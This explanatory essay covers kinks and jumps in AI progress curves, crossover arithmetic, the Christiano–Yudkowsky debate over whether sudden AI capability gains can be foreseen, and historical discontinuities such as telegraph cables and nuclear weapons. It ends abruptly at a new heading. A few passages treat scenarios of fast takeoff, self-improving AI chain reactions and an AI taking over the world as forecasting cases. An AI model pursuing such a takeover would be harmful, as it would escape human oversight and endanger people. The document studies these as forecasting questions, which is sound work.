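# Kinks in AI capability graphs: what happens to a trend when a new method overtakes the old ones

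## What kinks and jumps are

Researchers usually track AI progress on a task by plotting the best performance any system has shown so far, called the state of the art, against the date. This graph is the frontier curve. Several methods often compete at the same task, each improving at its own pace, and the frontier curve follows whichever is highest.

A kink can form where two straight lines cross on such a graph. The upper line, for an established method, climbs slowly, while the lower line, for a newer method, starts well below it and climbs faster. The frontier curve follows the upper line until the two meet and the newer method's line afterward, so it has a kink even though neither method improved suddenly. If the newer method's developers had published nothing until they were ahead, the curve would also have a jump. If the older method had been running out of improvements, the newer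 one might only have kept the old trend going. Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes to expect in AI and whether anyone can see the change coming, which matters to anyone who forecasts by extending a trend line.

### Jump, kink and smooth acceleration

A jump is a sudden change in the level of the frontier curve. A kink is a sudden change in its slope, with or without a jump. In a smooth acceleration, the slope rises gradually, so the change has no single date.

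A forecaster who extends the old line after a jump with no kink is wrong by a fixed amount. After a kink, the error starts at zero and grows every year until the forecaster adopts the new slope. If the trend accelerates smoothly, adopting a new slope helps only for a while, because any straight line through recent data soon becomes too shallow.

Other writers use the word "discontinuity" in different senses. AI Impacts is a research group that has studied the history of technological progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. Its example is a jump in machine chess in 2007, when a little over five years of progress arrived at once. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 essay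 on the forum LessWrong, counts a step in either an AI's capability or its rate of change, so its definition includes kinks as well as jumps. AI Impacts reports that discontinuities of more than about ten years of progress seem to be rare, but this finding concerns jumps and does not show how common kinks are.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

Some apparent kinks come from how the graph is drawn. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, its value after five years (32) is at 3% of the chart's height, so the curve looks flat at first and seems to turn upward around year seven. If the chart is extended to twenty years, the whole first decade falls within the lowest tenth of a percent of its height, and the upward turn appears around year seventeen. The turn moves because the chart ends later,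 even though the growth rate is constant.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so every doubling takes up the same height. If a quantity grows as y = A × 2^(t/T), where t is time and T is the doubling time, both in years, then log₂ y = log₂ A + t/T, which is a straight line with a slope of 1/T doublings a year. A real change in the growth rate, say from doubling every twelve months to doubling every six, bends the line at the date of the change.

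Linear and logarithmic axes are both common in graphs of AI capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the time horizons of two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, 293 minutes for version 4.5 and 719 minutes for version 4.6. On a linear axis, the step between them is taller than the climb from zero to version 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, it is about 1.3 doublings, which looks like solid progress rather than a new era. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, has risen in something closer to straight lines on a linear axis. Lewis regards the ECI and time-horizon graphs as essentially the same picture with different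 vertical scales.

Kinks are therefore best looked for on an axis where the old trend was straight, because a bend there is at least a departure from the earlier pattern.

### The arithmetic of a crossover

Let the old method score 100 + 6t and the new one 80 + 14t, where t is the time in years. The starting levels are invented, but the slopes are not. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the ECI, finds that its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. (Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.)

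At t = 0 the new method is 20 points behind. It gains 8 points a year on the old one, so the two meet after 20/8 = 2.5 years, at a score of 115. At this point, called the crossover, the slope of the frontier curve goes from 6 to 14, but its level does not jump. Someone who saw both scores at t = 0 and t = 1, when the gap had narrowed to 12 points, could have worked out the date of the crossover a year and a half ahead by assuming that both lines would stay straight.

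Now suppose that the technical history is the same, but the developers of the new method publish no score until t = 3. By then the old method has reached 118 and the new one 122. The public frontier curve jumps by 4 points, which would have taken eight months at the old rate of 6 points a year.

If the old slope is b, the new slope is d, and the first public result comes D years after the crossover, then the jump is (d − b) × D points, or (d/b − 1) × D years of progress at the old rate. The jump doesn't depend on the starting levels. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, half a year of secrecy produces a jump of eight months, and a jump of ten years would require seven and a half years of secrecy. Secrecy alone is therefore a poor explanation for very large jumps, unless the new method is improving many times faster than the old one.

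Jumps are harder to measure in real records, which consist of scattered points rather than lines. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600, and reached 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five of those years had passed, so the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time avoids counting a long gap between data points as a jump when progress over that gap was exactly what the trend predicted.

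The result also depends on the assumed shape of the old trend. If the measure in that example had been growing by a constant percentage, equivalent to 2 units a year at a level of 600, the same leap would equal about 81 years of progress instead of 95. AI Impacts treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential when the choice is unclear.

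When the record is sparse, the same procedure can turn a kink into two small jumps. Suppose the record of the two methods has one point a year, with 112 at t = 2, 122 at t = 3 and 136 at t = 4. The first step of 10 points is twenty months of progress at the old rate, made in twelve months. It therefore counts as a jump of eight months, even if both methods had been public all along and nobody happened to test them in between. The next step, measured against the old slope, counts as a jump of sixteen months. AI Impacts generally accepts a faster trend at the third point, after two surprises in a row. The kink may also go unlisted, because the group lists only jumps of ten years or more. With yearly data, a kink would reach that size only if the new slope were at least eleven times the old one.

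### Other ways for one method to replace another

A new method can overtake an old one without improving faster. Suppose the old method is at 112 when a new one appears at 124, and both improve by 6 points a year. The frontier curve jumps by 12 points, or two years of progress at the old rate, but its slope stays the same, so the curve has a jump without a kink.

A trend can also stay nearly straight as new methods arrive. Many technologies follow an S-curve: a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes continuous progress as a series of these curves merging as people invent one component after another. The made-up scores below show how two S-curves can add up to a nearly straight line.

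| Year | Old method | New method | Frontier curve | Straight line, 6 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 108 | – | 108 | 106 |
| 2 | 114 | 101 | 114 | 112 |
| 3 | 117 | 113 | 117 | 118 |
| 4 | 118 | 124 | 124 | 124 |
| 5 | 118 | 131 | 131 | 130 |
| 6 | 118 | 136 | 136 | 136 |

The frontier curve stays within 2 points of the line. Between years 3 and 4, the old method gained 1 point and the new one gained 11, so the curve has a corner at the crossover. Progress did not accelerate over the full seven years, but an observer with data only for years 2 to 5 would see yearly gains of 3, 7 and 7 and might conclude that it had. Without the new method, progress would have stopped at 118, but its arrival did not change the long-run slope.

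A smooth acceleration can also look like a kink. The curve 100 + 6t + 0.8t² starts at a score of 100 with a slope of 6, and reaches a score of 150 with a slope of 14 at t = 5. The two straight lines in the worked example have the same scores and slopes at the start and at t = 5. In between, the smooth curve and the kinked one differ by at most 5 points, at t = 2.5, the date of the crossover. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the ECI score of OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, is also 5 points wide, running from 133.0 to 138.0 around an estimate of 136.6.

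Fitting two joined straight lines to a record gives a breakpoint, the date when the fitted slope changes. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024. But a two-line fit to the smooth curve above would also give a breakpoint, near the middle of the record. To tell whether a breakpoint marks a real kink, an analyst needs statistical tests that compare how well the different shapes fit the data.

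### What a kink requires

A kink appears only if the new method is improving faster than the old one at the crossover and the difference shows up in the metric.

When a new method comes from behind in public view, the trend must get steeper where it overtakes the old one, because a line can cross another from below only if it is steeper. The size of the bend varies. If the old method was still improving at its usual pace, the whole increase in slope exceeds the old long-run trend. If it had been levelling off, part of the increase only restores the earlier pace, and in the table above all of it does. Forecasters care about the part that exceeds the old long-run trend.

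The choice of metric can move the crossover by years or hide the kink. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, guns were at first worse weapons than crossbows. By the fifteenth century the arquebus did more damage and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and was much less accurate. The gun had therefore overtaken the crossbow on a graph of damage but not on a graph of accuracy.

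AI benchmarks differ in a similar way. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four metrics. On one of them, an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, a single straight line fitted best. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, which may explain why the faster progress on other metrics did not carry over.

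*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) argues that slopes and speed-ups in benchmark scores have no real meaning unless the scores have natural units, and that most do not. A rise from 40% to 50% on a test may require a larger or smaller improvement in whatever the test is meant to measure than a rise from 50% to 60%.

The objection holds for smooth acceleration, since a suitable change of scale can straighten any gently curving line. It is weaker against kinks. Suppose a smooth function f converts the scores in the worked example to a better scale. The slope is then 6 × f′(115) just before the crossover and 14 × f′(115) just after it. The common factor cancels, so the new slope is still 14/6, or about 2.3, times the old one, and the kink remains. However, only the ratio at the crossover is preserved, and the argument fails if the conversion itself has a kink. That can happen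 when a scale joins an easy set of tasks to a harder one. Lewis suspects that something like this is behind the apparent acceleration of 2024.

### Five measurements

Five measurements are enough to describe a case of one method overtaking another and to compare that case with others. Here they are for both versions of the worked example.

| Measurement | New method public from t = 0 | New method public from t = 3 |
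| --- | --- | --- |
| First published result | t = 0, score 80 | t = 3, score 122 |
| Gap to the state of the art at that time | 20 points behind | 4 points ahead |
| Date of crossover | t = 2.5 | t = 2.5 in private, t = 3 in public |
| Jump in years at the old rate | None | Two thirds of a year |
| Slopes before and after | 6 and 14 points a year | 6 and 14 points a year |

The warning time is the time from the first published result to the crossover. It is two and a half years when the new method is public from the start, and zero when its developers wait until t = 3 to publish. Some histories also allow a crossover in computation, which is the amount of computing at which the new method becomes the better one. This need not coincide with a calendar date.

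A jump has no finite size in years if there was no earlier progress to compare it with. AI Impacts gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of these scooters in the world went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts treats such beginnings separately from jumps in an existing trend.

Identifying the first published result also depends on what counts as the new method. The reasoning models of 2024 came with several changes in the same few months. Epoch AI lists more computation at the time of answering, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) and written reasoning. Analysts who treat different changes as the new method may choose different first results, and so calculate different warning times for the same bend in the curve.

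## The argument over whether a kink can be seen coming

A long warning time helps a forecaster only if someone measures the new method while it is still behind and can tell from the results that it will get ahead. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this usually happens in large fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, expects the most important change in AI to come without a useful record beforehand. The two debated the point in 2021, partly in a transcribed discussion with Cotra, and others soon joined in.

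One critic of Christiano divided technical progress into qualitatively new ideas and incremental improvements to existing technology. Making a new idea usable takes a lot of detailed work, so its first working version is probably only slightly better than the state of the art. The critic therefore expected new ideas to change the slope of the frontier curve rather than its level. Progress would look gradual at almost every date, but extrapolating the earlier trend would fail whenever a new idea arrived.

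Christiano agreed with much of this, but he thought the first version is usually worse than the existing technology. People then work on it until it catches up, and in a big field they start paying attention well before it does. He gave solar power, digital computers, early automobiles and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) as examples. The warning time depends on this disagreement, because there is no warning if the first version is already slightly ahead.

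### Christiano's case in four premises

Christiano's argument needs four things to be true:

1. The new method starts below the state of the art.
2. If the field is large, people invest heavily in the new method before it gets ahead.
3. They publish results along the way.
4. An outsider can extrapolate those results as far as the crossover.

If all four hold, an observer sees two continuous curves and can estimate where they will meet. In one version of the argument, observers should be able to identify the winning technology at least three years before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

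Christiano held this view with moderate confidence. He gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, which he defined as the world economy doubling in one year without first having doubled over four years. He initially said this would break any plausible historical precedent. But AI Impacts had found two comparable accelerations in estimates of world output around the time of the agricultural revolution, and Christiano withdrew the claim, though he doubted the early figures. He gave a 10–20% chance to the more abrupt change that Yudkowsky imagines.

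### Whether new methods start behind

The first premise looks weakest in software. Processors and operating systems already handle many of the details that someone building a new machine would have to work out, so programmers can turn an idea into a working product quickly. Most commercial software also needs work on its interface and its connections to other programs, but the critic suggested that a very capable AI might need little of that work. If so, a new method might spend almost no time behind the old ones, and its first public test could set a record.

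The critic conceded that making a program run efficiently can also take a long time. The first AI with general abilities might be extremely slow, which would give people time to watch it improve.

AI companies also tend to test a new idea at small scale before using it in a large training run. The small version is usually worse than the best large model, so the idea starts out behind, at least inside the company. But large runs happen only periodically, and an idea that matures between two of them can reach the public in a single step.

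### What counts as a large field

How crowded a field is depends on how broadly it is defined. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but many more were working on flight in general, which included balloons and airships. If a small group made a breakthrough in AI with a new technique, a defender of Christiano's view could say afterwards that the technique was an uncrowded field, where jumps are to be expected. If every surprise can be explained this way, the view predicts very little.

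Christiano answered by drawing the boundary around the task. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the state of the art at something many people care about, even something as broad as making money. He accepted that this sometimes happens, but thought it accounts for a small share of progress. An analyst can check his version by picking a task on which people were spending heavily and asking whether the winning method had attracted a sizeable share of the money before it got ahead.

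The critic had two further doubts, the first about cause and effect. Christiano expects progress to be smooth when many people work on a problem, because they quickly find whatever improvements are available. But people may have crowded into the field because it currently offers many small, profitable improvements. In that case, the crowd would be evidence about the progress available today, but only weak evidence about whether a large improvement lies ahead.

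The other doubt was about averaging, which makes progress in a broad field look smoother than progress in its parts because a jump in one part has little effect on the total. The Manhattan Project may have been a fairly small jump in military technology when averaged over all branches, but it had an outsized effect. If a few inventions account for most of the impact, even a well-chosen average will jump.

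### Results that outsiders cannot see

A company that works in secret can see both curves, while outsiders see only the old one. Christiano thought large private projects were the main reason technologies still seem to appear suddenly. A team might put in twenty person-years before its first announcement and so collect plenty of data that no outsider has. He expected such surprises to shrink relative to the field as it grew, and thought they were already becoming less common.

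The history of reasoning models suggests this was too optimistic. OpenAI had a prototype of the relevant technique by November 2023, ten months before the first of these models appeared. Progress may have been continuous for people inside the company, but only they could have extrapolated it.

### How early an extrapolation can work

Even public results may not be enough to date a crossover. In the earlier example of two straight lines, the crossover comes at t = 2.5. If each of the new method's scores could be off by 2.5 points in either direction, an observer extrapolating from its scores at t = 0 and t = 1 might place the crossover anywhere from t = 1.7 to t = 5.8. At t = 2, extrapolating from the first and latest scores narrows the range to between t = 2.1 and t = 3.2, but by then the crossover is only six months away.

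Investment also makes the crossover harder to forecast, because it changes the slope that the observer is extrapolating. Suppose a new method starts 20 points behind and gains 7 points a year while the old one gains 6. It would take twenty years to catch up. If extra funding doubles its rate to 14 points a year, it would take two and a half. The second premise therefore makes the fourth harder to satisfy. Early investment makes the new method easier to notice, but a forecast based on its progress before that investment will put the crossover much too late.

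No one can extrapolate the performance of a method that does not exist yet. The critic thought a replacement for deep learning was unlikely to emerge in the following year but would not be very surprising within ten. Christiano similarly thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years but fairly unlikely to within five. Both could therefore accept that progress is predictable over a year or two. They disagreed more about how much that supports Christiano's general claim that AI performance will grow "relatively continuously and predictably".

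The critic also distinguished a smooth forecast from smooth progress. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the slope will jump from 6 to 14 points a year sometime in the next decade, but considers every date equally likely. The expected slope after t years is 6 + 0.8t, so the average forecast accelerates smoothly, even though every path the forecaster considers possible has a kink. A gently curving forecast may therefore reflect only uncertainty about when the kink will come.

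### Laboratory and commercial crossovers

A new method can beat older ones in the laboratory years before it does so commercially. The critic suggested tracking a method's maturity as well as the date, on a scale from theoretical idea to proof of concept, to beating the state of the art in the laboratory, to commercial product. In 2021 Christiano described deep learning as "currently useless for virtually all tasks", though he expected it to overtake people and other software in many important areas relatively soon. The critic replied that deep learning had perhaps already overtaken older methods in the laboratory but not in commerce.

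A laboratory crossover gives warning to someone forecasting sales or jobs, but it may come too late for someone worried about dangerous abilities, since an AI system can be dangerous before it is a finished product. A reply on Christiano's side is that a system intelligent enough to pose a major risk would also be intelligent enough to produce billions of dollars of value, so investors would have reason to fund its weaker predecessors. That reply is persuasive only if the predecessors show enough promise to attract the money.

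### Yudkowsky and the threshold

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* frames the disagreement as being about where improvements in early AGI systems will come from. Existing systems might keep moving up their present curves, or new systems might arrive on much steeper ones. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that when she writes about discontinuities, she usually means one system doing much better than a previous one. She thinks a sudden gain during the training of a single system matters only if it makes that system discontinuously better than its predecessors.

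Yudkowsky mainly compares AI progress to human evolution. He thinks abilities take off once intelligence is high enough, as they did when humans emerged from earlier hominids. When Christiano pressed him for predictions about earlier stages, he compared the request to asking for predictions about global warming at the *Homo erectus* level. Even careful measurements of *Homo erectus* would not have shown a trend leading to industry.

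He also compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to k further improvements. If k is below 1, one initial improvement produces a total of 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k). The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit. A steady rise in k can therefore produce a sharp change in what the AI achieves.

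In this model, however, a forecaster who can measure k will see it approaching 1. Christiano made essentially this reply when he pointed out that researchers can measure how well AI systems make further AI progress without human input. Forecasters could then see the chain reaction coming, if the tests capture the ability that matters. Yudkowsky's comparison with *Homo erectus* is a reason to doubt that the tests will.

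Christiano tried to settle the matter by offering to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. He thought Yudkowsky's view made bad predictions about many everyday events. Yudkowsky replied that they had already spent a fair amount of time trying to find disagreements about the years before the world started to end. Smooth AI progress now is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view if that view also allows for it.

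### Byrnes and a later paradigm

In *Foom and doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, says he expects human-level general intelligence to come from a later paradigm than large language models (LLMs, the systems behind current chatbots), and to arrive with little warning. He also doubts that further training can turn an LLM, which starts by imitating text, into a system that keeps learning from experience.

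Byrnes's scenario is compatible with Christiano's first premise, because early versions of the new paradigm would be far worse than LLMs. It conflicts with the second premise, because investors have little reason to put large sums into a method that looks irrelevant. If it takes little work to get from those early versions to superintelligence, investors may not have time to change their minds.

Cheap computation makes this easier to imagine. According to an estimate in the discussion of *Foom and doom 1*, 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations would cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and $30,000 five years later. That is perhaps about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. Many small groups could afford experiments on that scale. Low costs might also help forecasters, since more groups could test an early version and publish what they find.

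The usual reply to Byrnes is that memory and continual learning would probably work badly at first and improve gradually. But gradual improvement can still produce a sudden change in usefulness. If a system needs 500 demonstrations to learn a task that a person learns from five, few employers will want it, even if it is ten times better than the previous version. A graph of learning speed would then give more warning than a graph of commercial use.

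The size of the proposed kink also matters. Suppose an idea discovered around 2033 brings AI from its expected level to the point of taking over the world within a year, and this requires as much progress as the previous eight years combined. The slope would then have to rise about eightfold. In a milder scenario, a rival to the transformer, the neural-network design behind LLMs, appears in 2027, overtakes it in 2029 and makes progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. That would be a clear kink with two years of warning. Evidence that kinks of this smaller size are common would only weakly support an eightfold one.

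### New ideas that keep an old trend going

A third group doubts that new ideas usually change the slope. Many new ideas may instead continue an existing exponential trend, as in Moore's law, which the chip designer Jim Keller has described as a series of separate S-curves. In such cases, the critic's claim that trends cannot be extrapolated across new ideas would be wrong, even if nobody could foresee the ideas themselves.

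Scott Alexander applies this view to current AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), which addresses people who think AGI is far away because it requires a new paradigm. Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In a common form of the rule, if t years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least s more years is t/(t + s). Nine years after the transformer, this formula gives Alexander's figures of a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three more years and a 50% chance within nine.

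The same formula gives about a 10% chance within one year and 53% within ten. This is close to the critic's view that a replacement is unlikely next year but unsurprising within a decade. However, these odds depend heavily on which breakthroughs count. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the chain-of-thought and test-time computing methods of 2024, and counting from then would give even odds of a comparable advance within two years.

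Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would reach its potential quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. He expects companies to avoid risky alternatives as long as LLMs keep improving. If progress stalls, he thinks they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and then scaling will continue from where it left off, at the same rate.

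This makes Christiano's second premise hard to defend. If companies wait until LLMs stall before investing in a replacement, outsiders may get only months of warning. Alexander thinks forecasters don't need that premise, because the new method will continue the old trend. His argument about computers makes that less certain. A method that can use today's computing capacity from the start might improve much faster than LLMs did, and the frontier curve would then bend upward unless progress slowed again near the old trend. Knowing that spare capacity exists is not enough to predict which will happen.

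### Why the crossover may look smooth anyway

A selection effect may explain why new technologies so often seem to arrive without a jump in performance. Early versions tend to be promising in theory but bad in practice. People work on prototypes, and the technology becomes commercially viable as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. Buyers switch at that point, so the best performance on the market hardly jumps.

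Cars and refrigerators may fit this pattern. By one account, cars around 1910 were only a little better than horses. Early refrigerators could contaminate their ice with ammonia. Rockets may be an exception.

If selection is the explanation, a smooth crossover is weaker evidence for Christiano's view than it first appears. It fits his claim that new methods start behind, but it doesn't show that outsiders could follow their progress or predict when they would catch up. It also doesn't limit how fast the new method improves afterward. A product that is 1% better when people adopt it may improve at the old rate or at several times that rate.

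The selection effect is weaker when progress comes in large steps. If developers test a new method only in occasional, expensive training runs, its first competitive version may perform noticeably better than the old method. A record that includes failed and uncompetitive prototypes is more useful than a list of winning products because it shows how long the new method trailed the old one.

### Where the premises can be tested

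These claims can be tested separately against past cases because the evidence about secrecy, for instance, differs from the evidence about funding.

| Claim | Evidence against it | Cases that can test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New methods start behind | The first published result already leads | Historical jumps; image recognition; protein structure prediction |
| Large fields invest before the crossover | A poorly funded method wins a task on which others spend heavily | Disk drives; DNA sequencing; image recognition |
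| The results are public | Insiders can see the crossover coming long before outsiders can | Go; reasoning models; the models of 2026 |
| Outsiders can extrapolate to the crossover | Lines through early results miss it by years | Machine translation; the move from recurrent networks to transformers |
| New ideas only continue the old trend | The slope stays above its long-run value after the crossover | Computing hardware; DNA sequencing; the models of 2026 |

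Games are an awkward test of the second claim. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had been, and asked whether neural networks would produce a noticeable jump in a graph of chess-engine quality. Christiano and colleagues also record him saying that general investment in better software gives no reason to expect slow progress at Go. His standard is investment in the specific task, so a jump in Go counts against the claim about early investment only to the extent that people were already spending heavily on playing Go.

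## Jumps in 38 historical technology trends

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how technology has usually progressed. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The researchers wanted a rough base rate for jumps that they could adjust for AI. Their cases also test Christiano's first premise, that new methods start out behind the old ones.

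### How the researchers chose and measured their cases

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for good examples, and image searches for abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for metrics with usable historical data, so what they measured often depended on which records were available. They still had about fifty suggestions to investigate when they described the method. They skipped metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as one grocery store's weekly seltzer deliveries to a single street.

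The researchers measured jumps in years of progress at the old rate, as in the earlier example of a leap from 600 to 800 units that came 95 years early. They calculated the old rate as the average progress between the latest record and some earlier one, without fitting a line to the points in between. They called a jump "large" if it was worth at least a hundred years. One researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and the researchers call those that did "robust". A jump in a short or noisy data series usually isn't robust, because the series could plausibly have continued in many ways.

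| | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps over 100 years | Over 100 years and robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

One event can cause jumps in several trends, so there are fewer events than jumps. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, set records for both passengers and military payloads.

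The ten events in the last column are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. In about half of them, a different kind of technology took the record, as when a cable beat ships. The pyramid, the steamship, the gun and the bridge were mostly much bigger versions of things people already built. These four show that records can jump, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when one method overtakes another.

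AI Impacts treats these frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends, because the researchers mostly looked where jumps seemed likely. Nearly a third of their trends had a large, robust jump, and a random sample would probably have a smaller share. But the researchers studied some trends over limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the frequencies too low.

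Even in this sample, most progress came in smaller steps, and large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend. Still, Grace (2020) says in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the results made her think large jumps are more common than she had believed.

### The telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866

Before the first cable, messages between New York and London travelled by ship and took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the speed of a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary length. The best steamship averaged about 14 knots, and the record had been rising by about 0.21 knots a year since 1841. The first cable carried a short message at the equivalent of 455 knots. At the earlier rate, that gain of 441 knots would have taken 2,085 years, by AI Impacts' calculation.

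The cable was much less impressive in use. According to the Conversable Economist blog post *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took 16 hours to send, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours. The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. An engineer raised the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages.

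The cable was faster than a ship only for shorter messages. Using the transmission speed of the Queen's message, Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words, assuming the text was ready when the ship left. At the speed of Buchanan's reply, the threshold would have been about 3,400 words.

The second cable carried a short message 78 times as fast as the first. Its jump is smaller, at 1,335 years, because including the 1858 cable made the old trend much steeper.

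A well-informed observer in 1857 could have predicted the first jump's size better than its date. Telegraphs already worked on land, so a working ocean cable would clearly carry short messages faster than a ship. But an attempt to lay one had just failed, and engineers disagreed about how signals travel along very long cables. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, which draws on the same historical cases, Korzekwa (2022) traces the failure of the 1858 cable to this disagreement.

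That cable did give observers eight years' warning of a permanent one. Most of the delay came from a lack of money and public confidence. In 1865, a ship laid more than a thousand miles of another cable before losing the end at sea. Cyrus Field led all five attempts, and his persistence may have brought the technology forward by years. A forecaster extrapolating message speeds could hardly have accounted for his influence.

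### Nuclear weapons

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the weight of TNT that does the same job as one unit weight of the explosive. It rose from about 0.5 for early gunpowder to 1.85 in 1942, slightly less than two doublings in over eleven centuries. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, had a relative effectiveness of about 4,500, a little over eleven more doublings. At one doubling every 600 years, that increase would have taken about 6,800 years, which AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds to seven thousand.

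The result doesn't depend much on how one draws the old trend. Korzekwa notes that conventional explosives improved by 20% in the hundred years before 1945. At that faster rate, the same jump would still equal about 4,300 years of progress. The project tried two other versions of the old trend, and each gave more than three thousand years.

It is unclear whether the first nuclear weapons improved explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or $111,000 with a share of the Manhattan Project's costs included. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison somewhat favours conventional bombs, because it counts only the cost of their explosive.

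After discovering fission in 1938, physicists could see that a working bomb would probably far exceed the trend in conventional explosives, although nothing in the trend itself suggested a jump. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) estimates that nuclear sources store about a hundred thousand times as much energy as chemical sources of the same mass. Grace found no sources in between, and the weakest nuclear source on her list holds about a thousand times as much energy as the strongest chemical one. One critic of this kind of historical survey argued that a forecaster would have learned more from the atomic masses of uranium and its fission products than from any graph of explosives.

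Nobody could tell from the physics whether or when the bomb could be built. Manhattan Project scientists disagreed widely about its yield, and some expected it to fail entirely. They worked in secret, so outsiders had no results to extrapolate. As with the first cable, the size of the jump was easier to predict than its date.

### The superconductors of 1986 and 1987

Some materials, called superconductors, lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1911, physicists discovered the first one when they found that mercury superconducts below 4.2 kelvin (K), about four degrees above absolute zero. The record temperature had risen to about 23 K by 1973. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a copper-oxide ceramic that worked at about 35 K. A related compound, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 K the following year.

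AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts the 1986 ceramic as a 26-year jump and the 1987 compound as a 140-year jump. The 1987 compound raised the record by 58 K, which would have taken 141 years at the earlier rate of 0.41 K a year. Subtracting the one year that had passed since the previous record gives 140.

Physicists understood the standard theory, published in 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K, so an informed observer in 1985 had reason to expect, wrongly, that the trend would soon level off. Bednorz and Müller had been concentrating on oxides since 1983, when most others in the field worked on metal alloys.

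The 1986 result was less than a factor of two above the old record, and Grace thinks it was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons. It showed that the supposed ceiling was wrong and that a family of similar compounds was worth testing. Someone who understood this had about a year to prepare for faster progress, but had no obvious way to predict 93 K.

Here are the three cases by the five measurements, counting a method's first result as the first one on the chosen metric.

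| Measurement | Telegraph cables (speed of a short message) | Nuclear weapons (energy per weight) | Copper-oxide superconductors (temperature) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First published result | 1858, 455 knots | August 1945, 4,500 times TNT | 1986, 35 K |
| Gap to the state of the art | 32 times as fast | 2,400 times as powerful | 12 K higher |
| Date of crossover | 1858 | July 1945 in secret, August 1945 in public | 1986 |
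| Jump in years at the old rate | 2,085, then 1,335 in 1866 | About 7,000 | 26, then 140 in 1987 |
| Slopes before and after | 0.21 knots a year; about 4,400 a year from 1858 to 1866 | Doubling every 600 years; about every 18 months to 1960 | 0.41 K a year; 5.7 K a year |

The warning time is zero in all three cases, because the new method's first result on the metric was already a record. This counts against Christiano's first premise if the metric captured what people cared about. It only partly did for the telegraph, which was still behind on long messages, and for the bomb, which may have been behind on cost.

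### Methods held back by a threshold

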